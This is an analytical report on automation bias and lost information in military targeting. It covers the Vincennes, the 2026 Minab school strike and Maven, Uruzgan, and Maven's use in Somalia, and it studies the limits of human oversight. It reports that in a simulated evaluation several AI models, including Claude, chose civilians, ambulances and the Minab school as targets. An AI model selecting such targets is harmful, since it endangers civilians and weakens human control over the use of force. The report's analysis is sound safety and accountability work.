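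Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also more willing to change their answer when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made little difference to the civilians.

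Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the study cannot separate it from other causes. The cadets had scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

Both groups were probably less reluctant to accept correct AI advice than their recorded rejection rates suggest, which were 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

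Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not test omission errors. In rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so nobody had the chance to catch something the AI had failed to mention. People who handle wrong advice well may still miss omissions. In Skitka's experiment, the training that reduced commission errors had no measurable effect on omission errors.

Evidence from other fields suggests that automation bias depends heavily on who does the task and how much effort checking takes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. When studies did find the bias in such experts, the evidence was much weaker than in studies of paid online workers, who had little reason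 to be careful. Intelligence analysts are experts doing their own job, so experiments on students and the public may exaggerate how easily wrong advice would mislead them.

Analysts are short of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. Finding an item that the software never displayed takes even more effort, because the analyst has to start a new search with no sign that there is anything to find.

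### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* summarises the findings of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral Fogarty led. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The Vincennes' crew misinterpreted data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, and concluded that the aircraft was flying at fighter speed and descending, possibly to attack. On that basis, Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which hit the airliner nine miles away.

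The correct data was on the ship but was not easy to see. Aegis did not display speed and altitude on its main radar screen, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* adds that the large screens Rogers was probably watching would not have shown either number. Rogers depended on what the operators reported. Unless a display shows the trend, an operator also has to compare two readings taken seconds apart to tell a climb from a descent, which is easy to get wrong during a gun battle.

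Two nearby American frigates, the Montgomery and the Sides, had more accurate information about the airliner. Their radars showed it flying level or climbing, according to anonymous officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

Rogers also seems to have been looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Under that standard, if a number that could help show the aircraft is harmless stays on a secondary screen, its absence from the captain's view favours firing.

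Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good automated advice. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it. According to press accounts of the investigation, however, the system held the correct speed and altitude, and operators misread them rather than rejecting a correct identification. The case doesn't fit automation bias well either, because the crew's belief contradicted the computer's data. It is better evidence that a system can hold decisive information where people under stress misread it.

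### Is a human in the loop enough?

Critics doubt that leaving the decision to a person, a common answer to worries about military AI, is enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system. The United States has policies to ensure human oversight of the use of force, but *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

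Much depends on where in the process the person works. Suppose the software finds 70% of the items that matter, and a careful analyst finds 90% of those that he or she looks at. If the analyst reviews only what the software flags, together they find

0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

which is less than the software finds alone. The analyst removes false alarms, which may prevent a wrongful strike, but cannot restore a single miss. If the analyst instead looks at everything and the two make their mistakes independently, together they find

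1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 97%

Anyone who expects a person to catch the software's errors is assuming something like the second arrangement. Militaries use filters because nobody has time to look at everything, so they mostly have the first. The 97% figure is also optimistic, because good camouflage fools both people and software.

People may miss what an automated aid leaves out even when they can see all the data. Skitka's students had the gauges on the same screen as the aid, but still missed far more of the events it did not announce than students with no aid. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable* (2026) predicts that automation bias will keep clinicians from independently finding what an AI leaves out. This prediction is based on older automation research, not on measurements of clinicians.

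The evidence partly supports defenders of human oversight, who argue that these failures reflect poor conditions and that training, time and access to raw data would change the result. The cadets' results and Skitka's second experiment both suggest that training can reduce commission errors, but the support is weaker for omissions. Extra time helps only if people use it to look beyond the flagged items, and forcing people to slow down did not help them find rare targets.

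The case for raw data is stronger, as long as people see it. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined being pilots with a damaged engine. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges pointed to engine 2. The students read both recommendations side by side, along with how often each source was right. Their choices averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and they generally followed whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that the students in the simulator experiment failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and trusting the computer more.

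Targeting displays should show evidence that might contradict a label next to that label. An altitude trend beside the airliner's symbol might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. This doesn't help when the software has dropped an item, because the screen then has no label to put the evidence beside.

More accurate software may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software can still be worth using. Suppose a system misses 30 of 100 important items and wary analysts recover half of them, so the force loses 15. A better system misses only 5, but its analysts have stopped looking and recover none. The force is better off with the second system unless the 5 items it loses matter, on average, more than three times as much as the 15 lost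 with the first.

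## What went wrong before the strike on the Minab school?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once been part of the neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as an IRGC facility. This was a stale record, an entry that was correct when it was written but is no longer true.

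At least one American analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed. That information could have stopped the strike, but it never reached the people who approved the target. Nearly everything known about how this happened comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

### A school beside a naval base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated them by 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times (September 2026), reports that the separation work appears to have been finished by 2017. Even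 if the latest date is correct, the school had been visibly separate for about eight years or more when it was struck.

A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, play markings and rows where pupils could line up. Images from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, show dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of a CNN report.

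On the day of the strike, about an hour into the bombing of Iran, the school was phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but one father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. Both of his sons, aged 7 and 8, died.

Iranian state media reported 182 dead, of whom 168 were children and 14 were teachers. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) relayed an Iranian figure from November of 168 dead in all, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. The earlier reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. The Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* attributes the same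 numbers to the local prosecutor, so Amnesty's count may not be independent of the Iranian authorities. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A July letter from American senators, posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children.

Death tolls range from just over 150 to 182, but most later counts include 120 to 123 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) provides a partial check by matching some of the names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets.

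### A remark in the wrong system

The American military keeps its official records of foreign bases and other installations in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. The database also holds the national target lists and the no-strike lists, which name places that forces should not attack. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand.

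Each possible target has its own number and an organisation responsible for keeping its entry current. One of the Post's sources thought the organisation responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists review a building carefully when they first designate it as a target, but that it might then go unreviewed until a strike is under consideration.

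*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 while examining possible targets in Iran. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to MIDB, and the remark never reached commanders. Bloomberg also cites a New York Times account in which an analyst noticed that the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. Nobody has published the wording of the remark, so it is unclear how plainly it identified a school.

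The remark never entered the system people used to build target lists, so no software gave it a low score. Someone who had looked up the site in the other tool could presumably have found the remark in 2026. But at least two systems analysts use for remarks on images have historically not been connected to the targeting database, so a careful planner would have had to know which other systems to search.

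Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. The public accounts don't explain what these reviewers were looking for or whether they could see the 2019 remark. Targeting officials reportedly worked from seven-year-old imagery, but its age alone may not explain the mistake. The walls and playground appear in commercial images from 2018 or before, so an image from early 2019 should have shown them too. But NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that the imagery did not show the school. Perhaps it was older or less clear than the commercial images, or nobody recognised what was in it.

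The database's weaknesses were well known. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies" and as "unable to meet current needs". The DIA is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which automates more of the work. The replacement is years behind schedule, and both systems are in use. According to a Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg, MIDB is still the authoritative source, and no single system connects the many offices involved in targeting.

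MARS would not necessarily have prevented the error. Straight Arrow News names both MARS and the older database as sources of the outdated intelligence, and a new database keeps any mistakes in the entries it imports.

Keeping such records current takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand records, and finishing the critical ones took more than a year. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times.

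### The last days of February

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, work that had previously taken weeks or months, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German account of Bloomberg's investigation.

Analysts could not re-check every record in the time available. According to Aydogan (2026), who summarised CNN's July report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, they refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unverified. This order makes some sense because a missile launcher can move within hours, but a building's use can also change, and the older its record is, the more likely it is to be out of date. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes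 was more than ten years old, including the data on the base beside the school.

According to CNN's sources, the system staff use to develop targets carried warnings that some records relied on old data and needed another check. Only a senior officer could approve a site with such a warning for the strike list. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats an earlier CNN report's finding that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the mistake.

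A warning is easy to override when most targets on a list carry it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are no longer military, and that 700 of the records carry an age warning, including all 10. A target with a warning then has a 1.4% chance of no longer being military, hardly more than the 1% for the whole list, so a commander who overrides the warning will nearly always be right.

Even so, the rule from the second section favours a check. At a probability of 10 in 700, a check is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 69 times as bad as a wasted check. If each check takes an analyst two hours, checking is worthwhile if hitting a school is worse than wasting 138 hours of work. Checking all 700 records would take 1,400 hours, about a week for 35 analysts.

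A force without enough analysts could also keep unchecked buildings off the first day's target list. Waiting has a military disadvantage, because the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and people and equipment may leave a base once a war has begun. No public account indicates whether anyone at Centcom weighed that disadvantage against the risk of acting on old records.

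### Checks that were optional

Once a headquarters such as Centcom has assembled a target list, American doctrine allows its commander to begin target vetting, an "optional process" to reassess whether the intelligence behind each target is accurate. Officials then review new images and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the opening day of a new campaign.

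Bloomberg reports that Centcom vetted targets before the war, but public accounts do not establish whether it vetted the school. Either the vetting failed or Centcom skipped it, as the doctrine allowed. Vetting that relied only on MIDB would have missed the 2019 remark, although a recent satellite image could have revealed the same information.

People normally review targets again in the last day or two before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they notice something odd, they can request that computer-vision software compare images from different dates. Former military officials told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison before the Minab strike. Without one, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military, and so little reason to request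 one.

Another group of specialists might have looked for civilians instead of confirming a military target. The Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022, after an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians the year before. Its staff mapped where civilians were and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut some of the programme's teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few of the positions to help with the Iran campaign.

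No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. Officials involved in the investigation blamed the lack of a review on the cuts and on a separate decision to keep the team out of planning.

The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school. These specialists were probably better placed than most to notice a playground, because their job included finding schools and homes. But even in the old Centcom team of ten, each member would have had about 100 targets to examine within days. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year, but that doesn't establish that it would have saved this school.

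### What Maven did with the entry

The site was still classified as an IRGC facility when it went into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets. The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list of priorities, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Washington Post reports that, in the planning as a whole, Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

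Nobody has published how Maven calculates importance. A ranking that favored facilities of the IRGC's navy would have placed the site high, and without the word "school," the entry gave no basis for lowering it. Maven ranked the wrong target too high, whereas the usual failure is to rank important information too low, but the result for the commander was the same as if the software had put the evidence about the school at the bottom of a list.

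The building's exact label is also uncertain. In March, one of the Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the area. Later reports describe an IRGC naval facility.

Public accounts do not establish whether any of Maven's data sources contained the 2019 remark or a recent image of the playground. If one did, the software failed to surface it. If none did, a better algorithm inside Maven would have made no difference unless somebody had first connected the missing source.

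Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, but it is not clear why they expected this. Their expectation fits the pattern of omission errors described in the previous section.

It is harder to reconcile with CNN's account, in which a targeting system did flag old records. The warnings may have appeared in the system for developing targets but not in Maven, so a planner who worked only in Maven would not have seen them. Or both groups may have seen the warnings, and the staff who trusted Maven may have expected it to detect something more specific than a record's age. Neither account identifies the system that carried the warnings clearly enough to tell which explanation is right.

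Maven also sped up the work. Staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran much of this work took several minutes. Defense One (2026) argues that the strike indicates Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders still took part, but if they all started from the same entry, their agreement was not independent confirmation.

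### Software, database or command?

The table separates the causes as far as the published accounts allow.

| Where the information lost its weight | Main cause | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 remark never reached MIDB | Database design | Why nobody passed it on by hand |
| Later reviews left the entry unchanged | Analysts' work | Whether the reviewers could see the remark |
| Fixed sites came late in the re-checking | Decision about priorities | Who set the order |
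| Senior officers bypassed the age warnings | Command decision | Whether Maven displayed the warnings |
| Maven recommended the site | Software using a wrong entry | Whether Maven held newer evidence |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Reliance on software | Where the expectation came from |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Political and command decisions | Whether a review would have found the school |

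The recommendation was the only step that took place inside the AI-enabled system, and on the public evidence it followed from an entry that people had failed to correct. No published account describes an algorithm that received evidence of a school and scored it too low. Command decisions are the strongest candidate for the last avoidable cause, because someone with the authority to stop and check had already received a warning about the age of the data.

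The categories overlap. Commanders had to choose which records to check partly because the database made checking slow. A tool that produces a ranked list in minutes may make a delay of several days harder to justify.

### The dispute over AI's share

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they considered a common human error. By September, officials involved in the investigation were listing over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, the compressed schedule and the cuts to civilian-harm staff. Both statements can be true, because the software may have worked as designed while its users trusted it to do something it did not do.

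Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users' understanding of what such tools do often differs from the contract. Palantir's position may be a good answer on contractual liability, but it does not address whether the display gave users reason to think that someone or something had checked the entries. Since the strike, the company has added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target.

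Some former officials blame people for the strike and think AI would probably have prevented it. Albergotti's sources point to the analysts who compiled the target lists over many years. Albergotti argues that AI can take in far more information than such teams, and that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The school was also in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters reporting that Albergotti cites.

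This is plausible for software told to search for evidence against each target. But it is an argument about what AI could have done, and Centcom was already using an advanced AI-enabled system. Albergotti also wrote in March, before the reports about the 2019 remark, the bypassed warnings and the staff's expectations of Maven. Checking 1,000 sites in advance is also harder than finding one school in hindsight, because an automated search might flag many military sites that merely have a school nearby, and people would have to review those flags under the same deadline.

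Much of the early public argument concerned Claude, the Anthropic language model that was used with Maven at the time. According to the New York Times, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in target selection. A former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and would have been surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list.

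The American military has made a similar mistake without AI. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and American forces bombed it, killing three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. In 2026, some Centcom staff seem to have assumed that a piece of software had done this kind of verification.

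### An investigation without a public report

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, ordered the Pentagon's investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom kept it for further review. An American official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

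The military also skipped a step that might have traced the lost information. Analysts normally assess a strike's result in three stages. The first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike, while the American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

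Press accounts deserve some caution because their sources may want to shift blame from one agency to another, or from people to software. Several news organisations reporting the same fact may also have spoken to the same few officials. The changes to the building are much better established, because anyone can check them against commercial satellite images.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's 18-page report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report.

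In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the US elections at the earliest. That month, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, noted that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed. No release was known by early December. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion.

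## How does lost information change missions, and does automation make the losses better or worse?

Losing an important item can change a mission in four ways. A force may strike a protected site because evidence of civilians never reached the commander, as at Minab. An attack may surprise the force because nobody put the warning signs together, as happened to Israel on 7 October 2023. The force may leave a real threat in place. For example, if a detector scores a launcher too low, the launcher is missing from the map and aircraft fly past it on a route that planners thought was safe. The force may also point its sensors at the wrong area and miss later items too.

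Journalists can use the ruined building, victims' names and satellite pictures to trace a wrongful strike back to an old database entry. A launcher that the detector missed leaves almost no evidence if it never fires, so the public record probably overrepresents wrongful strikes relative to missed threats.

### Eight passes and two

Sensors can keep going to the wrong area even when every report is accurate. Suppose two areas are equally active, and a drone makes ten passes a day, eight over the north and two over the south. Each pass produces one report on average, so the north yields eight reports and the south two. If staff share out the next day's passes in proportion to reports, the north gets

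10 × 8 / (8 + 2) = 8

passes again. The north looks four times as active for ever, and nobody learns that the areas are alike.

The rule also handles real differences badly. Suppose the south becomes 10% more active than the north. The ratio of southern to northern reports then grows by 10% each time the staff share out the passes. The south needs 15 rounds to get half of the passes, but after 30 rounds it gets 81% of them, although it is still only 10% more active.

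Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the same problem for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, and the chance of visiting a district equals its share of recorded incidents. If the crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random but depends heavily on the starting record. If that record has eight incidents for one district and two for the other, the first has a 98% chance of permanently getting most of the patrols. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the officer ends up going only to the second.

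Ensign and colleagues propose giving each report less weight the more often the officer visits the district. In the drone example, eight reports from eight passes and two reports from two passes both equal one report per pass, so each area gets five passes. They also found that including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer goes, reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Intercepted radio calls might do the same for an army. Real staffs also consider the commander's priorities, so few would rely on the rule alone.

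The remedy doesn't work if the detector performs worse in one area. Suppose a dry area and a forested one are equally active and start with five passes each, but the detector's recall is 70% in the dry area and 30% in the forest. That gap is as wide as the one Manson reported between Afghanistan and the Philippines. Under the simple rule, the forest gets three passes in the next round, then 1.6, then 0.7. Counting reports per pass stops the decline but leaves the forest with three passes instead of five, because each pass there produces fewer reports. To correct that, the staff would need to know the recall in each area.

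### When a lost item changes nothing

Many misses are harmless because the commander would have made the same decision anyway. In the first section's warehouse example, a strike was worthwhile only above a 91% probability that the building held ammunition and no civilians. If the commander starts at 50%, the commander won't strike with or without the picture of the tents. The picture matters only if it moves the probability across the 91% threshold.

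Other evidence can also make up for a loss. Suppose three reports each describe the families in the warehouse, and any one of them would stop the strike. If the system has a 30% chance of losing each report, independently of the others, it loses all three only 2.7% of the time. But if it loses reports because no requirement mentions civilians, it will probably lose all three together.

An item can also arrive too late to act on, or reach someone who would have ignored it. The senior officers who bypassed the age warnings before the Minab strike might also have bypassed a vague remark about changes at the site, but a plain statement that children were playing in the yard would have been much harder to ignore.

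### From "children" to "early teens"

People lose information in similar ways without AI. On 21 February 2010, seven years before Project Maven began, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and all the casualties were civilians. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that the strike killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12.

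The vehicles were miles from a village that American special forces and Afghan troops were searching. A Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed their observations into a chat. The drone crew read the chat and spoke by radio to an air controller, who was with the troops and advised the ground commander. The screeners had no direct contact with the controller.

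Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the exchanges from the US investigation, which Major General Timothy McHale led.

| Local time | What the screeners reported | What the crew told the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | At least one child, then two | Two "possible children" |
| 07:10 | The vehicles were leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the troops | The crew did not pass this on |
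| After 07:30 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens" when the controller asked about age |
| Soon afterwards | One adolescent | One adolescent |

The crew quickly relayed a possible rifle sighting, but when the screeners reported children, the sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers, the crew answered from its own impression without consulting the screeners. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

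McHale concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. McHale also blamed flawed analysis by NATO commanders, according to CTV News.

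Besides the crew, the screeners and the special forces' operations centre in Kandahar were weak points. The screeners reported no women, but a woman who survived described stopping with the others to pray. The screeners also lowered their own count to one adolescent. At the operations centre, the three remaining senior officers were asleep during the most dangerous hours. The captain on duty had held the post for three weeks with little training, and made no entry in the log for two hours after 05:36.

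The same chain also exaggerated the threat. The ground commander asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached the helicopter crews as a call from troops already in a fight. The crews scrambled to rescue troops they believed were about to be overrun.

Software might have helped by forwarding the screeners' original words to the ground commander along with the crew's version. A model that summarised the chat could have repeated the crew's mistake, especially if its instructions ranked weapons above everything else. In experiments with chains of AI agents, Liu also found that information was lost at each handoff.

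### Reading more, tiring less

The best argument for automation is that people never look at most of the data. Suppose the Pentagon's 2024 accuracy figures, 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, both measure recall. If analysts have time for one image in 20, they find

0.05 × 0.84 = 4.2%

of the objects that matter. If Maven instead goes through everything and the analysts check all its flags, they find

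0.60 × 0.84 ≈ 50%

Analysts working alone would have to look at 60% of all the images to do as well. If Maven's recall fell to 30% in bad weather, they would need to look at only 30%, assuming their own accuracy didn't fall too.

This argument is strong for a search across a whole country but weak for a compound that a dozen people are already watching, because human analysts can look at everything there and the less accurate software adds little. The argument also assumes that the analysts have time to check every flag.

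Software doesn't get tired either. McHale found that nearly everyone on the night shift in Kandahar was much less experienced than the people on the day shift. A detector performs the same at four in the morning as at noon, unless it has broken down, as Israel's warning system had on the night before 7 October.

Human analysts have the advantage of making different errors. If two analysts each miss 20% of launchers independently, both miss the same launcher only 4% of the time. Two copies of one model miss the same 20%, so the second copy catches nothing the first one missed. An enemy who finds a camouflage net that fools the model can use it everywhere. But engineers can correct a model once and send the new version to every unit, which is much quicker than retraining thousands of analysts.

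Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, but he still wants to use human operators "less and less", Military Times reports. His estimate is consistent with using software for easy targets and people for camouflaged ones. But he gives no figure for human operators, so it doesn't show that people find more camouflaged targets than software does.

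Finding an object is also easier than judging whether it is a lawful target. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства* (2026) describes simulated operations in which the American startup Vals AI had leading American and Chinese models choose targets from drone and satellite images. The models often chose civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in Minab 70% of the time. The article gives no score for human analysts on the same images, and real analysts also failed to remove that school from a target list. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use a current model as the only check on whether a site is civilian.

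### Better per target, worse in total

Automation can make each decision more accurate and still cause more harm, because it lets a force make more decisions. Suppose a staff working by hand prepares 100 targets and misidentifies 1% of them, which leads to one wrongful strike. With software, the staff prepares 1,000 targets in the same time and misidentifies 0.5% of them, which leads to five wrongful strikes.

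A force could instead keep to 100 targets and use the time it saves to check them. Whether automation reduces the harm therefore depends partly on how commanders use the extra speed. Defenders could fairly reply that more strikes may also end a war sooner or destroy weapons that would have killed other people, and that a count of errors leaves out those benefits.

### Somalia before and after Maven

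In November 2026, The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published the most direct attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians, an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites Manson's reporting that Maven reached Baledogle, an air base used by American special forces, in December 2017. The strike and casualty figures in the table come from a summary of the analysis, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

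| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths.

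The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be chance. Samples this small often differ by that much with no underlying change. A researcher would need about 680 strikes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size.

Airwars collects and grades local reports. A "fair" grade requires at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths in reports graded fair or confirmed, while US forces accept only five. The minimums in the table add up to 104, more than the page's minimum of 91, so the new analysis probably includes weaker reports or later research. The official count is also a poor basis for comparison. The Intercept (2020) found that US Africa Command had tracked seven reports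 of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, yet acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In 2017, about three months into President Trump's first term, his administration designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It loosened the requirement that commanders have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation reports that forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of al-Shabab, the country's main insurgent group, even if that person posed no threat to the United States. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

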